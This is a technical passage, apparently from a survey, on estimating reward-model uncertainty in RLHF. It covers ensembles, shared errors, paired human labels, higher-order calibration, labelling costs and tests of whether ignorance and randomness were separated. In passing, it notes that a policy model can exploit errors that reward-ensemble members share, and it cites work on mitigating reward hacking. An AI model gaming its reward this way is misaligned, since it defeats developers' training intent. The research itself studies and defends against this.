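Most papers that use one of these methods don't compare it with the others. *RewardUQ* compared four: small heads, adapters, dropout and the Bayesian linear head. Its reward models started from either general-purpose Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork reward models with up to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen 3 models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. To limit compute, *RewardUQ* tested adapters and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

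The settings for each method were chosen on UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 62,000 training comparisons. Models were also trained on a Skywork dataset of 77,000 comparisons and on the 273,000 comparisons used for the Tulu 3 model. The final test was RewardBench.

The main metric asks whether a method is confident when it is right. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals around the two rewards don't overlap. Let $T$ and $F$ be the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and $CT$ and $CF$ the numbers of confident ones among them. The ranking score is

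$$\frac{CT}{T+0.2F}-\frac{CF}{F+0.2T}.$$

For example, suppose a model gets 80 of 100 pairs right and 20 wrong. If it is confident on 60 of the pairs it gets right and 5 of the pairs it gets wrong, it scores $60/84-5/36=0.58$.

The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings, but small heads beat it on UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size mattered more than the method. Small heads and the Bayesian head, which rely on frozen embeddings, did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model. They did worse than adapters and dropout when they started from a general-purpose model. Larger models scored higher, but with diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

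The advantage of starting from a reward model is useful to know, but it isn't mainly a finding about uncertainty, because those models had already learned from hundreds of times more preference data than the UltraFeedback training set contains. A Bayesian head on top of a reward model describes only the uncertainty about the head's own weights. It leaves out any uncertainty about what the language model learned from the 26 million pairs.

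*RewardUQ* also measured calibration by grouping similar predictions and comparing each group's average with the share of labels that agreed. The average error was typically below 10 percentage points. For the upper and lower bounds on the probability, the error was usually below 4 points, but it rose sharply for small heads on the 32-billion-parameter model. The error for the bounds counts only violations, so bounds of 0 and 1 on every comparison would have an error of zero.

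None of these metrics can show whether a method separates ignorance from choice randomness, because each test pair has a single label. Suppose people split evenly over two poems, and a model that has correctly learned this gives the poems equal rewards with very narrow intervals. The intervals overlap, so the prediction counts as unconfident, just like one from a model that has learned nothing about either poem. If people instead split 60–40 and the model has learned this, narrow intervals make its prediction confident, and the 40% of labels that go the other way count as confident errors. This matters less on RewardBench, where most pairs have a clearly better response, than it would on ordinary preference data.

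### How well disagreement predicts error

Gleave and Irving tested an ensemble of reward models against known probabilities. They trained a reward model on people's comparisons of summaries and treated its predictions as the true preference probabilities. They then drew new labels from these probabilities, trained the ensemble on some of those labels, and compared its predictions with the true probabilities. Because the choice randomness was known exactly, any difference was the ensemble's error.

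Disagreement between ensemble members predicted the size of this error only weakly. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and at best 0.36 with 42, which explains about 13% of the variance. The ensemble's average predictions were still well calibrated, so good calibration of the average is little evidence that disagreement tracks the error. On real human labels, using disagreement to choose which comparisons to label worked no better than choosing at random.

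A correlation of 0.36 can be close to the best achievable, because even a perfect estimate of uncertainty gives only the typical size of an error, and the actual error varies by chance. For example, if the errors were Gaussian with standard deviations that the ensemble estimated exactly, and these typically varied between comparisons by a factor of 1.6 in either direction, the correlation would be only about 0.4. However, the oracle was also a reward model trained on the same kind of data, so the test can't detect mistakes that the oracle and the ensemble share.

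Gleave and Irving suspected that the models in their ensemble were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained language model. Eisenstein and colleagues supported this by comparing ensembles of five models with different pretraining to ensembles of five that differed only in fine-tuning. All the reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. In one summarisation test, responses chosen by an ensemble's average reward beat the starting model's responses 90% of the time when pretraining varied and 87.3% when only fine-tuning varied. Responses chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time.

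Studies in other fields found similar results. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of models that predict a robot's movements, replacing five heads on a shared network with five separate networks improved the ratio of actual error to spread about twofold. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports that five heads with different settings were more informative than fifteen identical ones.

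Asghari and colleagues revived the case for small heads that take little compute, using an ensemble of 100. This is a step toward the thousands of members that Gleave and Irving had guessed might be enough. For each prompt, the system generates 16 responses and requests a label for the pair on which the heads' predicted probabilities vary most. The whole method used fewer than 20,000 labels and matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000.

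This shows that disagreement among the heads can help choose what to label, but not that it measures ignorance accurately. The method also updates the language model continually, which improved results a lot even without the heads. The labels came from a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, with choices drawn from the Bradley-Terry formula, so the experiment didn't test the heads on people whose choices don't fit that formula.

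### Errors that every member shares

Suppose each ensemble member's error in a reward margin is $b+e_k$, where $b$ is common to all members and $e_k$ is specific to member $k$. The spread between members depends only on $e_k$. If $b$ has a variance of 0.8 and $e_k$ has a variance of 0.2, the members' standard deviation is about 0.45. The average of five members has a typical error of $\sqrt{0.8+0.04}=0.92$, about twice that standard deviation. With 20 members, the typical error is still 0.90.

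*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves the corresponding result for training. As an ensemble of reward models grows, a language model trained on its average reward approaches the performance it would reach with the true reward, provided the members' errors average out to zero. If the members share errors, the language model can keep exploiting them.

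One source of shared error is the pretrained model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and Gemma differed systematically in the values they favoured, even when trained with the same data and settings. The members of an ensemble built entirely on one of these base models would share its bias, so their disagreement wouldn't reveal it.

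Different pretraining seeds don't remove every shared error either. In the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the preference data for a helpful assistant were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, the language model wrote lists about half the time. Most of the ensemble's members rewarded lists, so there was little disagreement to reveal the error. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves responses far from the original data, into a region where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

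The ensemble members also share their training data. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, point out that an ensemble whose members differ only in their seeds measures how much predictions depend on the seed, but not how much they would change with another sample of data. In a simple curve-fitting problem, they trained networks on 20 freshly drawn datasets with ten seeds each. The predictions varied more across these networks than within a ten-member ensemble trained on one dataset. Resampling the dataset for each member, as Gleave and Irving did, didn't fully close the gap.

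Jiménez and colleagues also show that shared error can be mistaken for randomness in the data. Where the networks in their ensemble had not yet learned a difficult part of the curve, they made similar predictions and estimated a lot of noise, although the true noise there was close to zero.

The same thing can happen with the tax explanations. Suppose the training data include thousands of such pairs, but the embeddings don't encode which explanation has the error. Given only the embeddings, either explanation is equally likely to be preferred, so the loss pushes every member's prediction to 0.5. The ensemble then estimates 0 for ignorance and 0.25 for choice randomness, as it does for poems that divide people evenly, even though nine in ten annotators would agree about each tax pair. Adding members or more data of the same kind won't change this. Members disagree when the data leave the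 prediction open, as in the earlier example where they ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, but here the data push them all to the same wrong answer. Copies of a Bradley-Terry model likewise all predict 50% for a cycle of two-thirds majorities.

Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of ignorance as lower bounds and checking for bias separately on held-out data. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) replies that such estimates can still be trustworthy locally if they are calibrated. Agreement among the ensemble members can't show that the estimates are calibrated.

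## Using repeated labels to separate the two

If the embeddings don't encode which of two tax explanations contains the error, every member of an ensemble will predict 50%, as if annotators were split. Collecting a second label on each pair would show whether they are, because two annotators usually agree about the tax explanations but agree only half the time about poems that divide people evenly. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) bases a training method on this idea. Nobody seems to have applied it to a reward model yet.

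### Why one label per comparison is not enough

A reward model gives the same prediction for all comparisons it can't distinguish, but their preference probabilities $p$ may still differ. Let $m$ be the average of $p$ over a group of such comparisons, and suppose developers collect one label on each comparison.

1. If a comparison's preference probability is $p$, its label is 1 with probability $p$.
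2. Nobody observes $p$. For a random comparison from the group, the label is therefore 1 with probability $\mathbb E[p]=m$.
3. Each label comes from a different comparison, so the labels are independent. A particular sequence of $n$ labels with $h$ ones has probability $m^h(1-m)^{n-h}$.

Only $m$ appears in the last formula, so case A, where $p$ is always 0.5, and case B, where it is 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance, give the same probability to every possible dataset. A group in which $p$ is 1 for half the comparisons and 0 for the rest does too. More labels give a more precise estimate of $m$, but all three groups would fit even unlimited data equally well. No loss function or network design can recover the spread of $p$ from these labels alone.

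A method can still produce an answer by assuming, for example, that similar comparisons have similar preference probabilities, but the answer is only as reliable as that assumption. Johnson and colleagues fitted several standard methods to a curve that varies slowly in some places and rapidly in others. With a large training set, an ensemble and a Gaussian process both gave low uncertainty estimates where they had failed to fit the rapid changes.

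They also cite a 2020 proof by Barber about confidence intervals for $p$. If no input appears twice and the method makes no assumptions, an interval that contains $p$ with high probability must also contain the label with the same probability. The label is always 0 or 1, so an interval that contains it must reach one end of the scale. For comparisons that split people evenly, a 95% interval must run from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time.

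Tests that use single labels have the same limitation. *Can we trust our models?* defines "epistemic calibration" as requiring that, among inputs with the same predicted distribution over $p$, the share of positive labels equals the mean of that distribution. A model that predicted "0.9 or 0.1" for every pair of poems that divide people evenly would pass, since half the labels would favour the first response. The paper proves that, under this property, the distribution's spread provides no information about the label beyond what the mean provides.

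### What a second label adds

Now suppose that two annotators, chosen independently from the labelling population, judge each comparison. Given $p$, both favour the first response with probability $p^2$. Over the whole group, this happens with probability

$$\mathbb E[p^2]=m^2+\mathrm{Var}(p).$$

If $p$ were the same everywhere, the probability would be $m^2$. The excess is exactly the variance that measures model ignorance.

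| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Both favour the first response | 25% | 41% |
| They disagree | 50% | 18% |
| Both favour the second response | 25% | 41% |
| Excess over $m^2=0.25$ | 0 | 0.16 |
| Half the disagreement rate | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The last row is the choice randomness, because two labels disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$.

A single comparison with two labels provides very little evidence, since the labels match half the time even in case A, so the agreement rate has to be measured over many comparisons. With 100 comparisons and a known average of 0.5, the excess has a standard error of at most 0.025, which is small enough to distinguish 0.16 from 0.

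Copying one label to make a pair doesn't work. *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia et al., 2025) proves that a model trained on such copies recovers only the total uncertainty, which is 0.25 in both cases. The paper also extends the method to numerical outputs, where the covariance between two independent answers equals the variance of the true mean across inputs that the model can't distinguish.

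Their result would apply to ratings. A model that can't check the tax rule predicts the same even mix of 5s and 1s for a tax explanation as for a poem that divides readers. If raters all agree about each tax explanation, the covariance between two people's ratings is 4 across such explanations and 0 across such poems.

### Predicting both labels

Johnson and colleagues train a network to predict the pair of labels jointly, first predicting one label and then predicting the other with the first label as an extra input. They compare this to a student peeking at someone else's answer, which only helps if the student doesn't already know the answer. So they use the size of the change in prediction, which they call cheating, to measure the network's ignorance.

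Write $q(y\mid x)$ for the predicted probability that one annotator gives label $y$, and $q(y\mid y,x)$ for the probability that a second annotator gives the same label once the first has given it. The estimated ignorance is

$$\hat V(y\mid x)=q(y\mid x)\,\big[q(y\mid y,x)-q(y\mid x)\big].$$

In case B, one label in favour of the first response raises the predicted probability of another from 0.5 to 0.82, so $\hat V=0.5\times0.32=0.16$. In case A, the prediction stays at 0.5, so $\hat V=0$. The system calculates these changes using a hypothetical label, so nobody has to label the new comparison.

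This works if the network is calibrated on pairs, meaning that each combination of labels occurs as often as predicted among comparisons with the same prediction. Johnson and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to second-order calibration, in which the model's predicted mean $m$ and variance $V$ match the actual mean and variance of $p$ among inputs with the same prediction. For yes/no labels, both labels favour the first response with probability $m^2+V$, both favour the second with probability $(1-m)^2+V$, and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability $m(1-m)-V$. The equivalence follows because the mean and variance determine these probabilities, and vice versa.

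Cross-entropy loss on pairs is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, so ordinary training pushes the network towards this property but doesn't guarantee it, especially with little data.

For a calibrated network, $\hat V$ equals the average squared gap between the prediction and the true preference probability. Chebyshev's inequality then implies that at least 95% of the true probabilities lie within $\sqrt{\hat V/0.05}$ of the prediction. This bound is loose. With $\hat V=0.001$ it allows a gap of 0.14, and with $\hat V=0.16$ it rules out no probability.

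Pairs can also correct a network that isn't calibrated. If its prediction is $\hat p$, the product $(Y_1-\hat p)(Y_2-\hat p)$ averages exactly $(p-\hat p)^2$ over repeated draws of both labels. Johnson and colleagues use this product on held-out pairs to widen the intervals until they are valid, which works for any model. Their example used a million held-out examples, far more than most developers could collect from people.

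### Results on ambiguous images

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs. More than 50 people sorted each image into one of ten classes, so the vote shares come close to the true probabilities. The researchers pretrained on a related dataset, then used 5,000 of the images for training and validation and the other 5,000 for testing. All methods trained on two random labels at a time, but only the pair predictors learned to predict the two labels jointly.

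They also made a harder version of the task by scrambling the centre of each image and adding classes that made the labels more random. If a method were accurate, its ignorance variance would equal its actual squared error. The table shows both, summed over classes.

| Method | Reported | Actual | Reported, harder task | Actual, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
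| Gaussian-process output layer | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Epinet (a small add-on network with random inputs) | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, network built for calibration | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled on the harder task, but its reported ignorance didn't change. The better pair predictor's reported ignorance was within 4% of its actual error on both tasks. It also matched the ensemble's 94.9% accuracy at naming the object on the standard task. Matching averages could hide errors that cancel out, so Johnson and colleagues also compared reported ignorance with actual error within bins of similar images. The average gap was 0.009 for the better pair predictor and 0.039 for the ensemble.

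These are strong results, but the test images came from the same source as the training images, and the theorem covers only that case. During reinforcement learning, a language model can soon produce responses unlike any in the preference data.

In a smaller experiment with text, Johnson and colleagues trained a 19-million-parameter transformer on pairs of true statements about digits of π. For digit 2,506, which it had not learned, adding "Sure, that's six" to its input made the model about four times as likely to answer with the same sentence. For digit 236, which it had learned, adding "That is 8" made almost no difference. The method sometimes failed badly on malformed sentences, because good calibration over all possible pairs of sentences is very hard. A pair of preference labels has only four possible outcomes, so calibration should be much easier.

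### What more than two labels buy

Two labels per comparison determine the mean and variance of $p$ but not the rest of its distribution. For example, case B has the same mean (0.5) and variance (0.16) as a group in which $p$ is 1 for 32% of comparisons, 0 for another 32%, and 0.5 for the remaining 36%, so pairs of labels have the same distribution in both groups. Three labels can't distinguish the groups either, because both distributions of $p$ are symmetric around 0.5. Four labels can, because they split two against two 4.9% of the time in case B and 13.5% of the time in the other group.

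Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) develop this into a general theory in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*. They call $k$ independent labels on one input a $k$-snapshot. A model is $k$th-order calibrated if its predicted distribution of snapshots matches the observed distribution among inputs it treats alike. Pair prediction is the case $k=2$. They prove that $k$ labels per input recover the first $k$ moments of the distribution of $p$, which are the averages of $p, p^2,\dots,p^k$.

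The number of labels a developer needs therefore depends on the measure of uncertainty. The variance split uses $p(1-p)$, which contains only $p$ and $p^2$, so two labels are enough. Entropy involves higher powers of $p$, so a developer can't use pairs of labels to detect the difference between choice randomness of 0.47 bits in case B and 0.36 bits in the other group.

As $k$ grows, the model approaches full higher-order calibration, in which the whole predicted distribution of $p$ is correct. For yes/no labels, the average additional error in $p$ is at most $1/(2\sqrt k)$, which is 0.1 with 25 labels and 0.05 with 100. Few developers would collect that many labels for every comparison.

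Ahdritz and colleagues also give a method that needs no retraining. It groups inputs by an existing model's predictions, collects snapshots for each group, and uses the observed distribution of vote shares as the prediction for everything in the group. The number of snapshots that their theorem requires per group is

$$N\ge\frac{2\big[(k+1)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)\big]}{\epsilon^2}$$

for yes/no labels, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error in the distribution of snapshots and $\delta$ is the chance of exceeding it. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this comes to about 1,000 comparisons for two labels each and 2,100 for ten labels each, or 2,000 and 21,000 labels in total. With more than two options per question, the cost rises much faster.

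Because the theorem covers the worst case, it requires about 400,000 comparisons with two labels each to guarantee that the estimate of $p(1-p)$ is within 0.01 of the true value. In practice, the plain disagreement rate from 1,000 comparisons estimates $p(1-p)$ with a standard error below 0.01.

On CIFAR-10H, Ahdritz and colleagues sorted images into 100 groups by predicted class and confidence. Their estimates of label randomness improved as they used more labels per image, with a significant gain beyond two. The images where the model's ignorance was highest relative to label randomness mainly showed objects at odd angles or in tight crops, which people still recognised easily.

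However, grouping by prediction is crude for preference data. If a 50% group contains equal numbers of case A and case B comparisons, annotators will disagree on 34% of them. The method then assigns every comparison a randomness of 0.17 and an ignorance of 0.08. Both figures are right for the group but wrong for the poems and for the tax explanations. A network trained on pairs can give the two types different estimates if its inputs let it distinguish them.

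### A procedure for preference data

The developers should choose at random which comparisons get a second label. If they request one only when the first annotator seems unsure, or discard pairs with conflicting labels, the agreement rate will be misleading. They should also choose the second annotator at random from the same pool as the first, and that annotator shouldn't see the first label.

The software should also randomise the display order separately for each annotator. Suppose that two poems are equally popular but 70% of annotators pick whichever is on the left. If two annotators see the same order, their labels agree more often than chance, and the excess of 0.04 looks like model ignorance. Separate random orders remove this excess.

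One convenient design keeps the ordinary reward and adds a second output, $\rho$, for the correlation between two annotators' labels. The reward margin gives $m=\sigma(r_1-r_2)$ as usual. The network then predicts:

- both favour the first response: $m^2+\rho\,m(1-m)$
- they disagree: $2(1-\rho)\,m(1-m)$
- both favour the second response: $(1-m)^2+\rho\,m(1-m)$

The ignorance variance is $\rho\,m(1-m)$, where $\rho$ is 0 in case A and 0.64 in case B. Limiting $\rho$ to between 0 and 1 keeps the variance from becoming negative. Johnson and colleagues sometimes got negative variances when their networks overfitted, so they added a penalty to discourage them.

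Swapping the two responses should turn $m$ into $1-m$ and leave $\rho$ unchanged. $m$ already behaves this way because it is computed from the reward margin. For $\rho$, one can run a small network on the embeddings of both responses in each order and average the two outputs. Another option is to include every comparison twice in the training data, the second time with the responses swapped and the labels flipped, as *Judging with Confidence* (2025) does for language models that predict preference distributions.

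The loss for a pair of labels is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed outcome. Comparisons with one label contribute the usual Bradley-Terry loss, so developers can train on a mixture of comparisons with one label and comparisons with two. A network that memorises its training pairs will estimate zero ignorance on them, even if it has learned little about new comparisons. The part that predicts $\rho$ should therefore be small, and training should stop when the loss on held-out pairs stops improving.

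Four possible outputs illustrate how to read the result:

| Both first / disagree / both second | Mean | Ignorance | Randomness | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% / 50% / 25% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | People split evenly |
| 41% / 18% / 41% | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.09 | Most people agree, but the model can't tell on which response |
| 49% / 42% / 9% | 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | People split 70–30 |
| 60% / 20% / 20% | 0.7 | 0.11 | 0.10 | Probably a clear preference for the first response |

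This method can also detect that a reward model has the wrong form. Suppose two-thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Every member of a Bradley-Terry ensemble then predicts 50% for each pair. But two annotators agree on a pair 55.6% of the time, compared with 50% for a true even split. The fitted $\rho$ would be 0.11 and the ignorance variance 0.028.

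A high $\rho$ doesn't show how to reduce the model's ignorance. More comparisons will help if they are relevant to the question, but the model may instead need better embeddings or a different choice model.

### The same annotator or a different one

If the same person supplies both labels, the measured ignorance includes uncertainty about that person's tastes. For example, if tastes in poems are fixed and evenly divided, each person's two labels always match, and a pair predictor gives an ignorance of 0.25, whereas labels from different people would give 0. Both figures are correct, because the model can predict how the population splits but not what this particular person prefers.

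Collecting repeated labels both from different people and from the same person allows a three-way split. Suppose a group of comparisons averages 50%, different people disagree on 30% of them, and the same person disagrees with their own earlier label on 20%.

| Part of the label variance | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Model ignorance | 0.25 minus half of 30% | 0.10 |
| Differences between people | Half of (30% − 20%) | 0.05 |
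| Variation within a person | Half of 20% | 0.10 |

Three labels per comparison are enough for this, two from one annotator and one from another.

In *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) try to separate disagreement between people from individual wavering without asking anyone twice. In one of their examples, a Van Gogh painting might make half of viewers content and half sad, or it might leave every viewer torn between the two. Their model lists the beliefs people might hold and gives each one a share of people and a distribution of choices. During training, it uses Bayes' rule and information such as the annotator's demographic group to estimate which belief produced each observed choice.

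On a survey benchmark, this reduced the error in predicted choices within demographic groups by 44% compared with the best alternative. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that many different lists of beliefs can fit the same choices and groups equally well. Their method chooses among them by preferring shorter lists and otherwise relying on what the language model tends to write. Repeated labels from the same person would directly measure how much that person wavers.

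### How close existing work comes

As of late 2026, no published reward model appears to predict pairs of labels on the same comparison and use their correlation to estimate its ignorance. Several projects collect or simulate repeated labels but use them differently.

Fang and colleagues draw five simulated votes per comparison and average them into a soft label. Halpern and colleagues also use vote shares as soft labels to fit a set of reward functions. Averaging doesn't stop a model from learning the preference probability. But cross-entropy on a soft label depends only on the average vote, so a model that outputs a single probability learns 0.5 in both case A and case B, no matter how many votes developers collect.

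*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures human variability from repeated reward annotations and model ignorance from disagreement among the members of an ensemble. The repeated annotations improve only the estimate of human variability, so errors that all members share still go undetected.

The most closely related paper is *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026). It treats a language model's prediction of how annotators will vote as worth a certain number of labels, called its trust, and then updates the estimate with real labels. If the model predicts that 50% of annotators will prefer the first response and the trust is 4, the ignorance variance starts at 0.05. Four labels in favour of the first response raise the estimate to 75% and reduce the variance to 0.02.

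In this model, the correlation between two labels is $1/(\text{trust} + 1)$, so trust plays the same role as $\rho$. By the single-label argument, comparisons with one label each therefore can't determine the trust without further assumptions. This approach would suit a reward model well because it also updates the estimate when a new comparison already has a few labels.

An initial experiment could use existing data from MultiPref, which has four labels, and therefore six pairs of labels, for each comparison. Training on half the comparisons and testing on the rest would show whether the predicted agreement between annotators matches the actual agreement.

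### More comparisons or more labels

Money spent on a second label could have paid for a new comparison. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a human-annotated preference pair cost 10 to 70 US cents, and a team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 a week. At those rates, second labels on 10,000 comparisons would cost $1,000 to $7,000 and take three to five weeks.

For learning the average preference, new comparisons are always at least as good. Let $V$ be the variance of $p$ within a group and $R$ the choice randomness. With a budget of $B$ labels and $k$ labels per comparison, the variance of the estimated average is

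$$\frac{kV+R}{B}.$$

If $V=0$, the choice of $k$ makes no difference. If $V$ is large, repeated labels are wasted on comparisons that have already contributed most of their information. But $V$ can't be estimated from one label per comparison. The table gives the standard errors for a budget of 1,000 labels. The last two columns assume that the average is known to be 0.5.

| Labels per comparison | Average preference, case B | Ignorance variance, case A | Ignorance variance, case B |
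|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | Not identifiable | Not identifiable |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.027 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.041 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

Collecting two labels per comparison instead of one lets developers measure the model's ignorance, but increases the error in the average by about a quarter. Collecting more than two improves the estimate of ignorance mainly when ignorance is low, while the error in the average keeps growing in case B. Two labels are therefore a good default. Developers who need the entropy split, or who want to identify individual comparisons that divide people evenly, could collect four or more labels on a small subset.

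Only some comparisons need a second label. With 50,000 labels, a team could label 40,000 comparisons once and 5,000 twice. If it divided the 5,000 into 50 equal groups by topic and prediction, each group would have 100 pairs of labels. That would be enough to recognise something like case B, but not to measure an ignorance variance of 0.02.

This arithmetic concerns estimates for a fixed group, but a real reward model also learns from the variety of its comparisons. Ahdritz and colleagues list the trade-off between more labels per input and more inputs as an open question. *Judging with Confidence* used two sets of 50,000 labels, one with ten labels on each of 5,000 prompts and the other with one label on each of 50,000 prompts. But it used supervised fine-tuning for the first set and reinforcement learning for the second, so it can't isolate the effect of repeated labels. The labels came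 from Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose randomness may differ from people's.

### Detecting ignorance without repeated labels

In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) use a larger model instead of a second label to examine words that a small language model is uncertain about. They count the small model's uncertainty as ignorance if the much larger model is confident about the next word, and as randomness in the text if the larger model is also uncertain.

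They then trained a simple classifier on the small model's internal activations to predict which case applies, without access to the larger model. On Wikipedia articles, with models of 7 and 65 billion parameters, the classifier scored an AUROC of 0.93. A classifier that used only the small model's uncertainty scored 0.54. The activation-based classifier still scored 0.79 on computer code, which it hadn't seen in training. These figures exclude words for which the larger model was only moderately unsure. With those included, accuracy on Wikipedia fell from about 85% to 75%.

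Another of their tests, which needs no larger model once in use, inserts one of the small model's own guesses into the prompt and measures whether the model then repeats it. The inserted guess resembles the hypothetical label in pair prediction, but the model never trained on independent pairs of answers, so the size of the change in its prediction has no guaranteed meaning. The test scored between 0.61 and 0.71 on LLaMA models but about 0.54 on Pythia models, no better than the small model's uncertainty alone.

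Developers could adapt the classifier by training it to predict where a small reward model predicts 50% and a much larger one is confident. It would probably attribute the tax explanations to model ignorance if the larger model had learned the rule. If neither model had learned it, the classifier would attribute them to human randomness, along with the poems. Developers could estimate how often that happens by collecting second labels on a random sample of the comparisons where both models predict 50%.

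## Testing whether the separation worked

If a method reports choice randomness and model ignorance separately, developers can test it by changing one of them and checking that only the matching estimate responds. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues call an estimate consistent if it follows its own kind of uncertainty, and orthogonal if it doesn't react to the other kind. Consistency alone isn't enough to show that the separation worked, because an estimator that outputs only total uncertainty rises with both label noise and lack of data, and so passes both consistency tests.

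| Test | Estimated ignorance | Estimated randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Train on more relevant comparisons | Falls | Stays the same on average |
| Flip 20% of the training labels | Depends on its source | Rises from 0.09 to 0.192 where nine in ten annotators agree |
| Predict on unfamiliar prompts | Rises where the predictions get worse | Matches how split people are on those prompts |
| Collect many votes per held-out comparison | Matches the squared error of the prediction | Matches the observed split |

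### More training data

For the first test, developers train the same reward model on different amounts of data, for example 1%, 10% and 100% of the comparisons, and apply each version to the same held-out set. Ignorance should fall as the data grows. If the model has second-order calibration, its average estimate of randomness should stay the same, because its estimate for any group of comparisons it treats alike equals the group's true average of $p(1-p)$. Estimates for single comparisons can still change. If $p$ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1, the estimate starts at 0.125 and ends at 0.25 or 0 once the model has learned $p$.

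A simpler check is to retrain on the same data with a new seed. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that this shouldn't change the randomness estimates either.

Image classifiers often fail the data-size test, in either direction. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022), Wimmer, Sale and colleagues trained classifiers on 1% to 100% of the available images, and estimated randomness fell with more data in three of four cases. It usually rose in experiments by de Jong and colleagues. Training length may explain the difference, since de Jong and colleagues made more passes over the smaller datasets to avoid underfitting. A network that has memorised a small dataset makes confident predictions, which look like low randomness, while an undertrained network's predictions are less confident. Reward-model developers should therefore stop each training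 run when its held-out loss stops improving.

A drop in estimated ignorance is, by itself, weak evidence that the separation worked. Young points out that one widely used estimator has the decline built into its formula. In one of Young's experiments, disagreement among ensemble members shrank about a thousandfold while the true ignorance stayed the same.

### Flipped labels

For the second test, developers reverse each training label with probability $f$. A preference probability of $p$ becomes

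$$p'=(1-f)\,p+f\,(1-p),$$

and the label variance becomes

$$p'(1-p')=f(1-f)+(1-2f)^2\,p(1-p).$$

With $f=0.2$, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74 and the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.192. An even split stays even, so the randomness of the birthday poems should stay at 0.25.

De Jong and colleagues expect ignorance to stay roughly constant when labels are flipped, while Wimmer and colleagues expect some increase because noise makes the pattern harder to learn. The effect depends on where the ignorance comes from. If a model has learned that $p=0.9$ from 100 relevant labels, flipping raises the variance of its estimate from about 0.0009 to 0.0019. In case B, where nothing in the data shows whether $p$ is 0.9 or 0.1, flipping turns the candidates into 0.74 and 0.26. The total variance stays at 0.25 while the randomness rises, so the ignorance variance must fall, from 0.16 to 0.058. Dividing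 the ignorance variance by $(1-2f)^2$ converts it back to ignorance about the original $p$, which is still 0.16.

If comparisons have two labels each, the developers must flip each label independently. Suppose $p$ is 0.9 everywhere and they instead reverse both labels on 20% of comparisons. Two annotators still agree as often as before, so the randomness stays at 0.09, and the reversals add 0.102 of ignorance. With one label per comparison, these two kinds of flipping produce the same data, so a method trained on it can't respond correctly to both.

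Foglia and colleagues tested their network on a simple curve-fitting problem. Tripling the noise left its ignorance estimate unchanged when it had learned from pairs of independent answers, but when it had learned from single answers, the estimate peaked exactly where the data were noisiest.

### Unfamiliar prompts

The third test usually compares familiar inputs with inputs from another source. Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on random polygons. With a Laplace approximation, almost all of the extra uncertainty was in the ignorance estimate, but with an ensemble, the estimates of ignorance and randomness both rose.

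A reward model isn't always ignorant about unfamiliar prompts, though. A model trained on English comparisons may predict Japanese preferences quite well if its pretraining included Japanese. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) instead uses selective classification, which rejects the predictions with the highest estimated ignorance and measures accuracy on the rest. However, when each comparison has only one label, rejecting comparisons that split people also improves accuracy, so an estimate of total uncertainty can do well. Developers need several votes on each unfamiliar comparison to check whether estimated ignorance rises with actual error.

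### Many votes per comparison

Suppose a held-out comparison gets $v$ votes, and $k$ of them favour the first response. An unbiased estimate of its randomness is

$$\frac{k(v-k)}{v(v-1)}.$$

The more obvious estimate, the vote share times one minus the vote share, is too low on average by a fraction $1/v$, where $v$ is the number of votes. With four votes, that is 25%.

To check ignorance, developers can compare the vote share $q=k/v$ with the predicted mean $m$. Even a perfect prediction will miss the vote share slightly because the votes are a sample. With 20 votes on poems that divide people evenly, the squared gap averages 0.0125. Subtracting the sampling noise gives an unbiased estimate of the squared error:

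$$(q-m)^2-\frac{k(v-k)}{v^2(v-1)}.$$

Its average should match the average ignorance variance.

Developers should run both checks within groups of similar predictions, as Johnson and colleagues did with images. A developer with ten votes on each of 500 comparisons could sort the comparisons into ten groups by predicted randomness. Each group's observed randomness would have a standard error of about 0.01.

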